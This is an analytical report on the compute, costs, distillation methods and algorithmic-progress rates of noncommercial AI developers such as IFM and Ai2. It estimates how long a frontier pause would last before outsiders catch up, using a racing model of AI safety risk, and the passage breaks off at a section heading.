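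The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably below 15%. But the public share of all capacity understates states' ability to train models relative to companies, because companies use much of their capacity to serve customers, which an institute that gives its models away doesn't need to do. The size of the largest single machine is a better guide to what a state could train.

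The next table shows the largest run each machine could complete in 90 days if it did nothing else, again at 40% of its peak 16-bit performance.

| Machine | Who uses or owns it | Compute in 90 days (10^24 FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (1,024 H100s) | Ai2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Jean Zay (1,456 H100s) | French state | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy | 45 | 0.7 |
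| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | 136 | 2 |
| Colossus, in March 2025 | xAI | 616 | 9 |

El Capitan could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about six weeks. The American government therefore owns enough computing power to train a 2025 frontier model, though not one the size of Grok 4. El Capitan would probably deliver less computing power in a training run than the table shows, because its peak performance is theoretical and it was designed for scientific simulation.

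Public owners almost never give a machine like this to a single model. The French model Lucie 7B is typical. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours on Jean Zay's H100s over about three months, roughly 5% of the 12.75 million those chips can provide in a year. If France had given the project all of those hours, it could have trained a model with almost as much compute as GPT-4, but no other French research project could have used the chips that year.

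Switzerland has been much more generous to its open model, Apertus. The Apertus team estimates that a training run like its own takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about two-fifths of the national supercomputer, Alps, which has a little over 10,000. Apertus still got only a tenth of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. With all of Alps for a year, the team could in theory have passed 10^26 FLOP, but at the efficiency it achieved, the total would have been nearer 9 × 10^25.

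### Which states could pay for a frontier run?

A government needs surprisingly little computing power to train a model like K2 Horizon. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own models, estimates that a 90-day run would take about 2,200 A100s, the same type of chip TII used for Falcon. By the study's formula, that run would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than IFM used for its flagship.

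The study also lists about 350 H100s for 150 days, but the formula then gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so one of the two scenarios probably has the wrong duration. It assumes that chips run at 55% of their peak and that H100s use faster 8-bit arithmetic. With the more cautious assumptions above, the 90-day run would need about 1,000 H100s and cost around $4 million to rent. Dozens of governments could afford that. Finding people who can use the compute to train a good model would be harder, as Apertus shows.

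Renting the computing power for a training run the size of GPT-5's would cost about $93 million, and the complete project would cost perhaps $300 million or $400 million. That is less than the $600 million the United States paid for the El Capitan supercomputer, and most large or rich countries could afford it. The NSF, which has a budget of about $9 billion, contributes an average of $15 million a year to Ai2. Nonprofits are limited by money, but whether these countries train such a model depends mostly on how much they want one.

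Matching Grok 4 would cost around $700 million in computer rental and possibly $2 billion to $3 billion in all. The United States, China, the richer Gulf states and the European Union could pay this, and a few large economies could do so on their own if they made it a national priority. Owning the world's leading machine costs much more. Colossus cost about $7 billion, and the trend that Pilz and colleagues found implies $14 billion for the leading machine of mid-2026 and $25 billion a year later. No public body has spent anything close to that on an AI supercomputer for open research.

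The European Union has made the largest public plans. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, on top of the supercomputers that member states already share through EuroHPC. A month later, the whole Union had the equivalent of only 50,000 H100s, public and private, in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. In 90 days, one gigafactory could complete a training run almost five times the size of GPT-5's, even if its chips were no better than H100s. But companies would use these sites too, and Europe's main joint effort to build open models is still small. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, research centres and companies, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, roughly a quarter of Ai2's award, plus time on EuroHPC machines.

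Abu Dhabi already pays for open models, and it could spend far more on them. Renting enough chips to train all six K2 Horizon models would have cost about $13 million by the method above, before experiments and staff. The university's H200 chips also serve other projects. The Emirates and the United States plan to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026). Colossus needed about 0.3 gigawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate, 1% of the campus would power about 33,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 40 times the size of K2 Horizon's. Nothing suggests that IFM has a claim to that 1%, but the emirate wouldn't have to build anything beyond the planned campus to provide it.

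For most of these states, access to chips may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Pilz and colleagues argue that the United States could cut off the supply to any foreign project that threatened its lead, because it controls the design of the best chips and several steps in making them. It could therefore refuse export licences to stop a state-funded builder in Europe or the Gulf from attempting a frontier run, even if the builder had signed no agreement. China is the main exception because it makes its own chips, though they are worse and scarcer. Refusing licences would also do little to stop a run the size of K2 Horizon's, which needs only about a thousand chips, because many governments and universities already have that many.

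## Can a small budget be offset by building on other developers' models?

Building on other developers' models probably lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. That would roughly offset the difference between IFM and a company like Moonshot, but not the 27-fold difference between K2 Horizon and GPT-5. Matching GPT-5 would also require waiting for better methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability each year.

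### Starting from a company's weights

Pre-training takes most of the compute in a model's development. A developer that downloads a company's finished weights skips that stage and needs compute only for the training it adds. Ai2 did this with Tülu 3 405B, applying its own post-training recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training a model of that size takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP per trillion tokens, which is as much as IFM used for its whole flagship model. Meta trained Llama on many trillions of tokens.

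Ai2's Tülu 3 405B rivalled models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on several benchmarks, according to the Associated Press. But much of the credit belongs to Meta, because Ai2 built Tülu on Llama 3.1-405B, which had already matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index in the summer of 2024. Isolating Ai2's contribution would require comparing Tülu with Meta's own post-trained version of the same weights, rather than with OpenAI's models.

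Starting from someone else's weights also limits what a developer can change. Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, told the Associated Press that scientists are limited in what they can do by fine-tuning a downloaded text model, and that he wanted them to be able to train their own.

IFM trains its own base models, including the one behind its reasoning model K2 Think V2, but it borrows designs. According to IFM's K2 Team, the three larger dense models in the K2 Horizon family use the depth, width and attention-head settings of Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size, and the two mixture-of-experts models follow a DeepSeek design. Copying a proven design costs nothing and saves a builder some of the experiments needed to develop its own.

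### Learning from text that other models wrote

IFM's work on mathematics shows how distillation from "teacher" models to a "student" works in practice:

1. IFM collected about 250 million distinct problems, most of them generated by programs.
2. It had two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve them and write out their reasoning.
3. It discarded solutions that ran past 15,500 tokens or contained stray formatting.
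4. It joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one document and added the documents to the pre-training data.
5. It had gpt-oss-120b rewrite many of the Qwen solutions as study guides, debates, interviews and lessons, so that the student would not see only one style.

IFM did similar work for programming and general reasoning. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the K2 Horizon corpus are synthetic. The table gives the sizes of the largest datasets, but the amount of each used in training may differ.

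| Data | Written by | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that plan, weigh evidence or explain, based on web documents | gpt-oss-120b | 3.2 trillion |
| Maths solutions rewritten as study guides and dialogues | gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 trillion |
| Maths solutions | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 trillion |
| Programming tasks with reasoning and solutions | gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 trillion |
| Maths solutions | gpt-oss-120b | 0.4 trillion |

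IFM also used public datasets from Nvidia, and about three quarters of the web text it kept from them was synthetic too.

IFM did not check most of the answers. The K2 Team reasons that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would waste good training text and reduce variety. As a result, the method takes little compute. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so the 800 billion tokens from Qwen3-32B took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for training the flagship. Even if a model of that size had written all 10 trillion tokens, the total would have been about a quarter of the flagship's training compute. These figures understate the chip time used, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text and IFM threw some of the output away.

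K2 Horizon is probably stronger than gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote most of its synthetic text. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an ECI of 140.8, and K2 Horizon's is probably between 148 and 152. A model can surpass the one that wrote its synthetic text because it also learns from human text and from its own trial and error. For the flagship, IFM used reinforcement learning to train five versions with different specialties, such as search and tool use, and merged them into one model.

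IFM used stronger teachers for the last stage, supervised fine-tuning: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was announced seven weeks before K2 Horizon's release. It also found ways to get better examples than a teacher would produce unaided. When a model failed a programming task, IFM reran the task with an "advisor" that could see the reference solution and added hints to the model's reasoning. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%.

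All the teachers named so far are open-weight models, so IFM didn't need outputs from Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. Its previous model relied much less on synthetic text. *K2-V2* describes a deliberately cautious pre-training mix of mostly natural text, plus about 950 billion words of questions and answers generated by the small Mistral-7B-Instruct. IFM's lag shrank with K2 Horizon, but IFM also changed the model's design and post-training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

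### How much compute does distillation save?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold but probably not tenfold. He calls the evidence patchy. The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek's R1, whose outputs were used to train Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
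|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored more than 20 points lower on GPQA. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach the student's MATH score more than 100-fold, but reduced the compute needed for its GPQA score only several-fold. A developer that distils to do well on one test can therefore look far more efficient than it is.

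Two broader comparisons led Ho to his estimate. Ai2's Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so it accounts for at most a six-fold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they learn from and only somewhat worse. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini just 56% of the time. The gap looks larger on the ECI, where GPT-5 mini scores 145.6 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference equal to about four months of frontier progress.

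The first comparison measures savings in data and the second measures savings in parameters, so neither directly measures savings in training compute. "Several-fold" is a reasonable summary, but the saving could be twofold for a builder that wants broad knowledge and much larger for one that only wants a maths model.

### Waiting for cheaper methods

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, thanks to better designs, training methods and data. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor each year, the time to make up a shortfall is:

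years = ln(shortfall) / ln(yearly factor)

If a 27-fold shortfall shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, it closes in three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If it shrinks by a factor of 6, it closes in 1.8 years. The yearly factor, which nobody knows well, matters much more than the size of the shortfall. A 24-fold shortfall would close only about a month sooner at either rate, and a 200-fold shortfall, like the one with Grok 4, would take three years at a factor of 6 a year.

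Older estimates are around 3 or 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed halves every eight months (2.8 times a year), Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times, and the 3 times that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from open models alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6. The method relates a model's capability to its training compute like this:

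C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of Llama, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

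The weakest part of this estimate is k, because each generation of Llama had only four models. Using k from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 means no progress, so the shortfall would never close. Another estimate, which follows the models with the best methods at each date rather than the highest scores, gives a factor of 9 a year.

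The Rosetta estimate excludes distilled models because the compute that went into their teacher models would distort it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers what trailing developers do more often, which is to match an ability that someone else has already shown. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published it as a summary of a longer post. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the post fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. The author expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

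| Yearly factor | Basis | Time to close a 27-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimates | 3 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best models | 1.8 years |
| 9 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best methods | 1.5 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 14 months |
| 20 | MIRI, the author's expectation | 13 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 10 months |

A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called 60× an overestimate, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the Rosetta estimate, nevertheless appears to agree that 3× per year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

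Small developers may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade come from innovations that help more as the training run gets larger. Innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold in total over that period. If so, a university that trains a small model would see much slower progress than any of the rates in the table.

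### Testing the rates on K2 Horizon

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, and K2 Horizon's estimated range is centred on the same score. If the two models are equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level fell 27-fold in 13 months, or 22-fold a year, which is almost exactly the rate MIRI's author expected. But GPT-5's compute and K2 Horizon's score are both rough estimates.

A bigger problem is that much of the 27-fold difference already existed when GPT-5 came out. Alibaba had released the July version of Qwen3-235B two weeks earlier. By Epoch AI's figures, it used a fourteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored 145.8 on the ECI, about 4 points below GPT-5. When the Rosetta value of k is converted to the ECI's scale, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 10 points, so the 4-point difference accounts for a factor of less than 3. Alibaba was therefore getting about five times as much out of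 its compute as OpenAI, perhaps partly through distillation.

A fairer comparison starts from a model that was efficient for its time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 and used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven months later, IFM used 2.4 times less compute for K2 Horizon. If K2 Horizon scores 148, efficiency improved about 4-fold a year, and if it scores 150, about 9-fold. These rates fit the Rosetta estimate better than MIRI's.

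A developer that already uses efficient methods can expect its compute to go perhaps 4 to 9 times further each year. But it can match a particular closed model sooner than this rate implies, because the closed model probably wasn't trained as efficiently as possible. If IFM did match GPT-5, it took 13 months, compared with the 22 months expected at a rate of 6 times a year.

These times apply only to a fixed target. Leading companies also benefit from better methods, and they are adding compute, so a developer that relies on efficiency gains alone never catches up with a leader that keeps improving its models.

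### The dispute over copying

Developers of closed models complain that rivals are catching up by copying their models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy it.

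If each of the 100,000 Gemini answers had run to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1 billion, compared with around 4 billion for distilling R1. One billion tokens might be enough to copy a narrow skill. MiniMax allegedly collected a hundred times as much, which Nathan Lambert thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Even that is a hundredth of the synthetic text that IFM got from open models.

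The complaints cover how much text the companies took, but not how much ability they gained from it. Measuring that gain would require training the same model with and without the copied text, and no accused company has published such a test. Lambert also points out that strong reasoning usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

Test scores don't settle the matter either. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones. Distilled models might well show this pattern if their developers had collected answers to benchmark-like questions, but so might models whose developers had written such questions themselves.

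Ho's argument depends on whether copying helps trailing developers more than leaders. If both gain equally from a method, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Published ideas spread fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But the leaders read the same papers and can study open models. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research. Distillation is the one advantage that goes mainly to trailing developers, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from, but Ho doubts that it makes up for having a tenth of the compute.

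His analysis is about companies, and a fully open developer is in a slightly worse position. IFM published 21.6 terabytes of training data and the software that produced it. Companies with larger budgets can now use both, so any lead IFM gains from better data lasts only until the next release.

### What if the supply stopped?

Some companies that once published their best models have begun to withhold them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark are available only through an interface, according to Epoch AI. Muse Spark, from April 2026, has an ECI of 155.1, three and a half points above Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the same table. Muse Spark came out two months after the first closed model to reach its score. If Meta had released the weights, open models would have trailed closed ones by two months that April instead of about five.

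The change may not last. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models. Meta later moved away from them, but in April 2026 it was reportedly planning to release open versions of its new models eventually. Baidu, by contrast, moved towards openness by releasing ERNIE 4.5 as an open model, citing DeepSeek's example.

If closed companies managed to block copying altogether, IFM would still have all the teacher models it names. But Moonshot and DeepSeek might improve more slowly, which would leave IFM with weaker teachers for its next model. Nobody can say how much weaker without knowing how much Moonshot and DeepSeek depend on copying.

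If companies stopped publishing weights, the loss would be larger but would come slowly. Nobody can withdraw models that are already public, and IFM's two main pre-training teachers were 13 and 16 months old when K2 Horizon came out. The flagship also had much of its ability before IFM brought in Kimi K3. It scored 84.9% on GPQA Diamond at the end of mid-training and 87.3% after reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The newer teachers probably mattered more for tool use, which GPQA doesn't test.

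Nonprofits that start from a company's weights would be affected by the change first. Without a successor to Llama 3.1 405B, Ai2 would have to work with models it could afford to pre-train itself, and its largest so far has 32 billion parameters. Licences can also limit what nonprofits can use, even while the weights stay public. IFM removed text generated by Llama and Qwen2.5-72B from some of the public datasets it used, presumably because of the licence terms on those models' outputs.

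Suppose "several-fold" means three to five times, and a builder lost all of that saving on the same budget. If methods improved 6-fold a year, they would take 7 to 11 months to make up the loss. If they improved 3-fold a year, they would take 12 to 18 months. The builder's lag would grow by about that much. This estimate may be too optimistic, because progress might also slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most efficiency gains may come from better data, and much of IFM's better data came from other companies' models.

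A builder could also spend more. Renting three to five times the compute used for the K2 Horizon flagship would cost about $10 million to $17 million. Abu Dhabi could easily afford that. Ai2's largest award provides $30 million a year for all its work, so a single run would use a third to more than half of that year's award money.

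## If the leading developers paused, how soon would noncommercial builders catch up?

If the leading companies stopped improving their models today, a noncommercial builder like IFM would probably need 1.5 to 3.5 years to catch up. A commercial open-weight company would need 7 to 16 months. Both estimates divide a score gap by a yearly rate of progress, and the rate is less certain than the gap.

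### Gap divided by pace

Suppose the leading companies agree on a capability ceiling at the level of their best current model and keep to it. An outsider (any developer that hasn't joined) goes on improving. The time it needs is:

years to reach the ceiling = score gap ÷ outsider's progress per year

The outsider's pace could be estimated from either of two rates that Epoch AI gives for the frontier, 14 points a year since September 2024 or 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, an outsider would repeat the leaders' recent gains as fast as the leaders made them. At 6, it would progress at the slower rate the leaders managed before they found a major new method.

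| Outsider | Score gap | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial open-weight company | 8 points | 7 months | 16 months |
| Noncommercial builder | 20 points | 17 months | 40 months |

The 8-point gap is the average that Epoch found for the best open models in early 2026. The 20-point gap is a realistic illustration. When K2 Horizon was released in September, it trailed the best closed model by 14 to 18 points. By mid-November the best score in the index was 173, 21 to 25 points above K2 Horizon's estimated score.

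The formula gives a lag of seven months for the 8-point gap, while Epoch AI's own figure is four. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for ties, which counts a model as caught up once it is within the margin of error. Without that rule, Epoch AI's lag is six months. The stricter rule suits a pause better because the outsider has to reach the ceiling. The remaining month's difference arises because the frontier rises in jumps. The formula uses a two-year average of 14 points a year, while the six months are the time closed companies took to cover one particular stretch.

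### How fast do outsiders improve?

Epoch's two rates describe the leaders, but its scores also show how fast other models have improved. The best open-weight models rose from 139.7 (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) to 157.3 (Kimi K3, July 2026), or about 12 points a year. The best-documented noncommercial models rose from 111.7 (Falcon 180B) to between 148 and 152 (K2 Horizon) in three years, or 12 to 13 points a year. At that pace, gaining 20 points would take 18 to 20 months.

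The noncommercial figure combines results from two institutes, though, and doesn't show the years when TII had given up on large models. A single builder may improve much less steadily.

An estimate based on compute is more cautious. Ten times the compute adds about 10 points on the ECI, and better methods make the same compute perhaps 4 to 9 times as effective each year. A builder with a flat budget would therefore gain 6 to 9.5 points a year and need 25 to 40 months to gain 20. To keep gaining 14 points a year, it would have to multiply its effective compute by 25 annually, for example by using four times as much compute and methods that make it six times as effective. A state could pay for that for a while. Starting from about $3 million for K2 Horizon's largest model, the cost of renting compute for each year's training run would rise to about $12 million after one year and $50 million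 after two.

IFM has done better than the flat-budget estimate. It gained at least 8 points in the nine months between K2-V2 and K2 Horizon, even though the new flagship used less than half as much training compute. But companies' open models generated much of IFM's training text, and a pause might cut off the supply of better models.

A pause would leave outsiders with fewer new models to copy, but it wouldn't remove the ones that already exist. The best closed models would presumably stay on sale, and outsiders could keep training on their outputs. Companies might try to prevent this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports measures against unauthorised distillation alongside his plan for a slower pace. For IFM, which learns from open-weight models, the effect would be indirect.

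A mixed case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the noncommercial builder is 20 points behind, the best open-weight model is 8 points behind, and no better open model appears during the pause. The builder might gain the first 12 points at the fast rate, because it has stronger public models to learn from, and the last 8 at the slow rate:

12 ÷ 14 + 8 ÷ 6 = 0.86 + 1.33 = 2.2 years, or about 26 months

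The best single guess is probably that a builder like IFM would catch up in two years or slightly more. Release schedules add some time, because a builder that publishes a major model every nine months may pass the ceiling internally well before it releases the model.

A pause could also speed outsiders up by bringing them more people and money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance AI. Ai2 lost its leading researchers to Microsoft partly because only companies could pay for work at the largest scale. If those companies stopped such work, some researchers might go to whoever continued it.

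There is no good evidence on how many researchers would leave. Amodei's plan leaves the companies plenty to do, since he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In his second essay, he says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, but it suggests that restraint can attract researchers as well as drive them away.

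Investors who wanted to profit from the leaders' absence would be less likely to fund nonprofits, which can't sell shares, than companies that hadn't signed. A government could react faster. By the rule of 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, gaining 20 points would take 100 times K2 Horizon's compute, which would cost about $340 million to rent. In principle, a rich state could pay for this and reach the ceiling in a single training run of a few months.

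That calculation extrapolates the rule a long way. Grok 4, released a year before K2 Horizon, used about 200 times as much compute and is probably no stronger, which suggests that a government couldn't count on gaining points just by adding compute. It would also need a team that knew how to use the chips.

**AI that speeds up its own development.** Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, an outsider might also speed up once its models matched the closed models of that summer, which scored 161 to 162. It would then still need 11 to 12 points to reach 173, more than half of the 20-point gap. A nonprofit would benefit less than a company because it doesn't have the chips to run thousands of AI systems as researchers.

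### Would that be long enough?

Amodei argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it "bought us even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels. For a pause to last that long, the nearest developer outside it has to be 14 to 28 points behind if it improves by 14 points a year, or 6 to 12 points behind if it improves by 6. A noncommercial builder 20 points behind would take more than a year to catch up at either rate, while a company 8 points behind would take that long only at the slower rate.

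His plan is for a slower pace, however, and he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay. If the leaders keep moving, the outsider closes the gap only at the difference between the two speeds:

years to catch up = score gap ÷ (outsider's pace − leaders' reduced pace)

If the leaders slow from 14 points a year to 7 and the outsider continues at 14, the outsider needs 34 months to close a 20-point gap, instead of the 17 it would need if the leaders stopped. In those 34 months the leaders gain 20 points, which would have taken them 17 months at full speed. The slowdown has therefore delayed them by 17 months, the same as a complete stop. The delay is the same at any reduced speed, provided the outsider moves as fast as the leaders used to. An agreement to slow down therefore lasts longer than a complete stop but gains no more time for safety work before the outsider catches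 up.

The result is different if outsiders depend on the leaders for new methods. An outsider that improves by 6 points a year never catches leaders who have slowed to 7, so the leaders could keep to that pace for as long as they liked. Amodei's plan therefore depends more on whether outsiders can improve by themselves than on the current size of the gap.

Some of his critics want far more time. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough. At 14 points a year, outsiders would have to start 70 points behind to take five years to catch up. The nearest one would have to be about as weak as TII's Falcon 40B, a model from May 2023. A pause that long has to include outsiders or stop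 them, because it can't rely on them being slow.

### Which outsider comes first?

With several outsiders, the pause lasts only until the first one reaches the ceiling. If the open-weight companies need 7 months and the noncommercial builders need 17, the pause lasts 7 months, and getting Ai2, IFM and every university to sign would not lengthen it. A closed company that refused to sign could limit the pause just as much. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, from August 2026, was seven points behind the best model then in Epoch's table, or about six months at the fast rate.

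If the companies joined, the noncommercial builders would limit how long the pause could last. It could then last 17 months instead of 7, or 40 instead of 16. A noncommercial builder's signature would add time only once the companies had joined. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are therefore much higher priorities than Ai2 for anyone negotiating an agreement now.

Chinese companies will also be harder to persuade. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A Chinese company that signed would therefore give up a realistic chance of catching the leaders. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an account of the reactions to Amodei's first essay, the commentator Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese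 AI. Amodei says that a slowdown must not let China overtake. So the most likely agreement for now is one that Chinese companies don't join, and in that case the absence of noncommercial builders would not affect how long the pause lasts.

Scher and colleagues reach similar numbers by a different method. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last until the next closest actor did, "likely in a couple of years". They don't say who that would be, but if governments could bind the American and Chinese companies, it might well be a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi rather than another company. Apart from Google DeepMind's models, the best model in Epoch's September table from a developer based outside the United States and China is Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5 in April,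 well below the estimate for K2 Horizon.

The government behind IFM and TII would at least be convenient to negotiate with, because one decision could cover both institutes and both depend on chips that need American export licences. A treaty between the United States and China would also cover those two countries' public institutes, including Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The agreement would provide this extra time only if it limited which weights companies publish as well as how fast they develop models. A company that agreed to a ceiling at today's frontier could still improve its model by the 8 points needed to reach it, then publish the weights. A noncommercial builder could then download a model at the ceiling 7 to 16 months into the pause and train it further. Post-training costs far less than building a comparable model from scratch, so the builder might pass the ceiling soon afterwards.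 To get the full 17 or 40 months, the agreement would have to keep published weights some distance below the ceiling, which is the promise open-weight companies have been least willing to make.

### Does a team that doesn't want to win still matter?

Many noncommercial builders do not want to lead, though the argument so far has treated every outsider that reaches the ceiling as a threat to the pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of how rivals affect a leader's caution, which helps show when motives matter.

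In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions cost speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

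Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. A large µ means teams differ widely in ability, so cutting precautions helps a team relatively little. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1, meaning a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Spread µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
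|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, and a wider spread in capability makes it less likely. The one exception is that extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when the spread is wide and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

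AI developers publish benchmark scores, so the last column is closest to their situation. In that case, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. Additional teams raise the risk only because the top two tend to be closer together when there are more random draws. A builder that everyone knows to be far behind the second team has no effect. The model therefore supports ignoring Ai2 or the Swiss universities while the race is on.

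If the developers that pause act as one team, the nearest outsider takes second place, and their lead over it shrinks each month. How much this matters depends on how badly the outsider wants to win. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and leave unequal enmity as a possible refinement, but their reasoning for two teams extends easily to the unequal case.

If the leader has an advantage ∆ and a safety level s, the second team has to accept a safety level of s − ∆ to draw level. Winning is therefore worth s − ∆ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the second team's enmity. The second team prefers to hold back as long as s is no more than ∆/e. With a lead of 0.3 and a rival whose enmity is 1, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.3 if the rival is to hold back, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity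 is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and the rival will still hold back. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who succeeds, so it never has a reason to cut its own precautions.

A builder that doesn't want to win is harmless in this model, even in second place. Three features of the model limit how far this applies to a pause. Capabilities are fixed, so no team catches up. The race ends with the first success, whereas a pause is meant to keep anyone from passing the ceiling, whatever their motives. Most importantly, teams in the model keep what they build, while an open developer gives its model to everyone, including companies and governments that badly want to win and have the chips to develop it further. Their enmity then matters rather than the builder's, so the builder's modest ambitions offer the pause's participants little reassurance.

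IFM's motives are also mixed, because the Emirates have ambitions in AI. Its enmity, in the model's sense, is therefore probably above zero but well below the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A ceiling below the frontier

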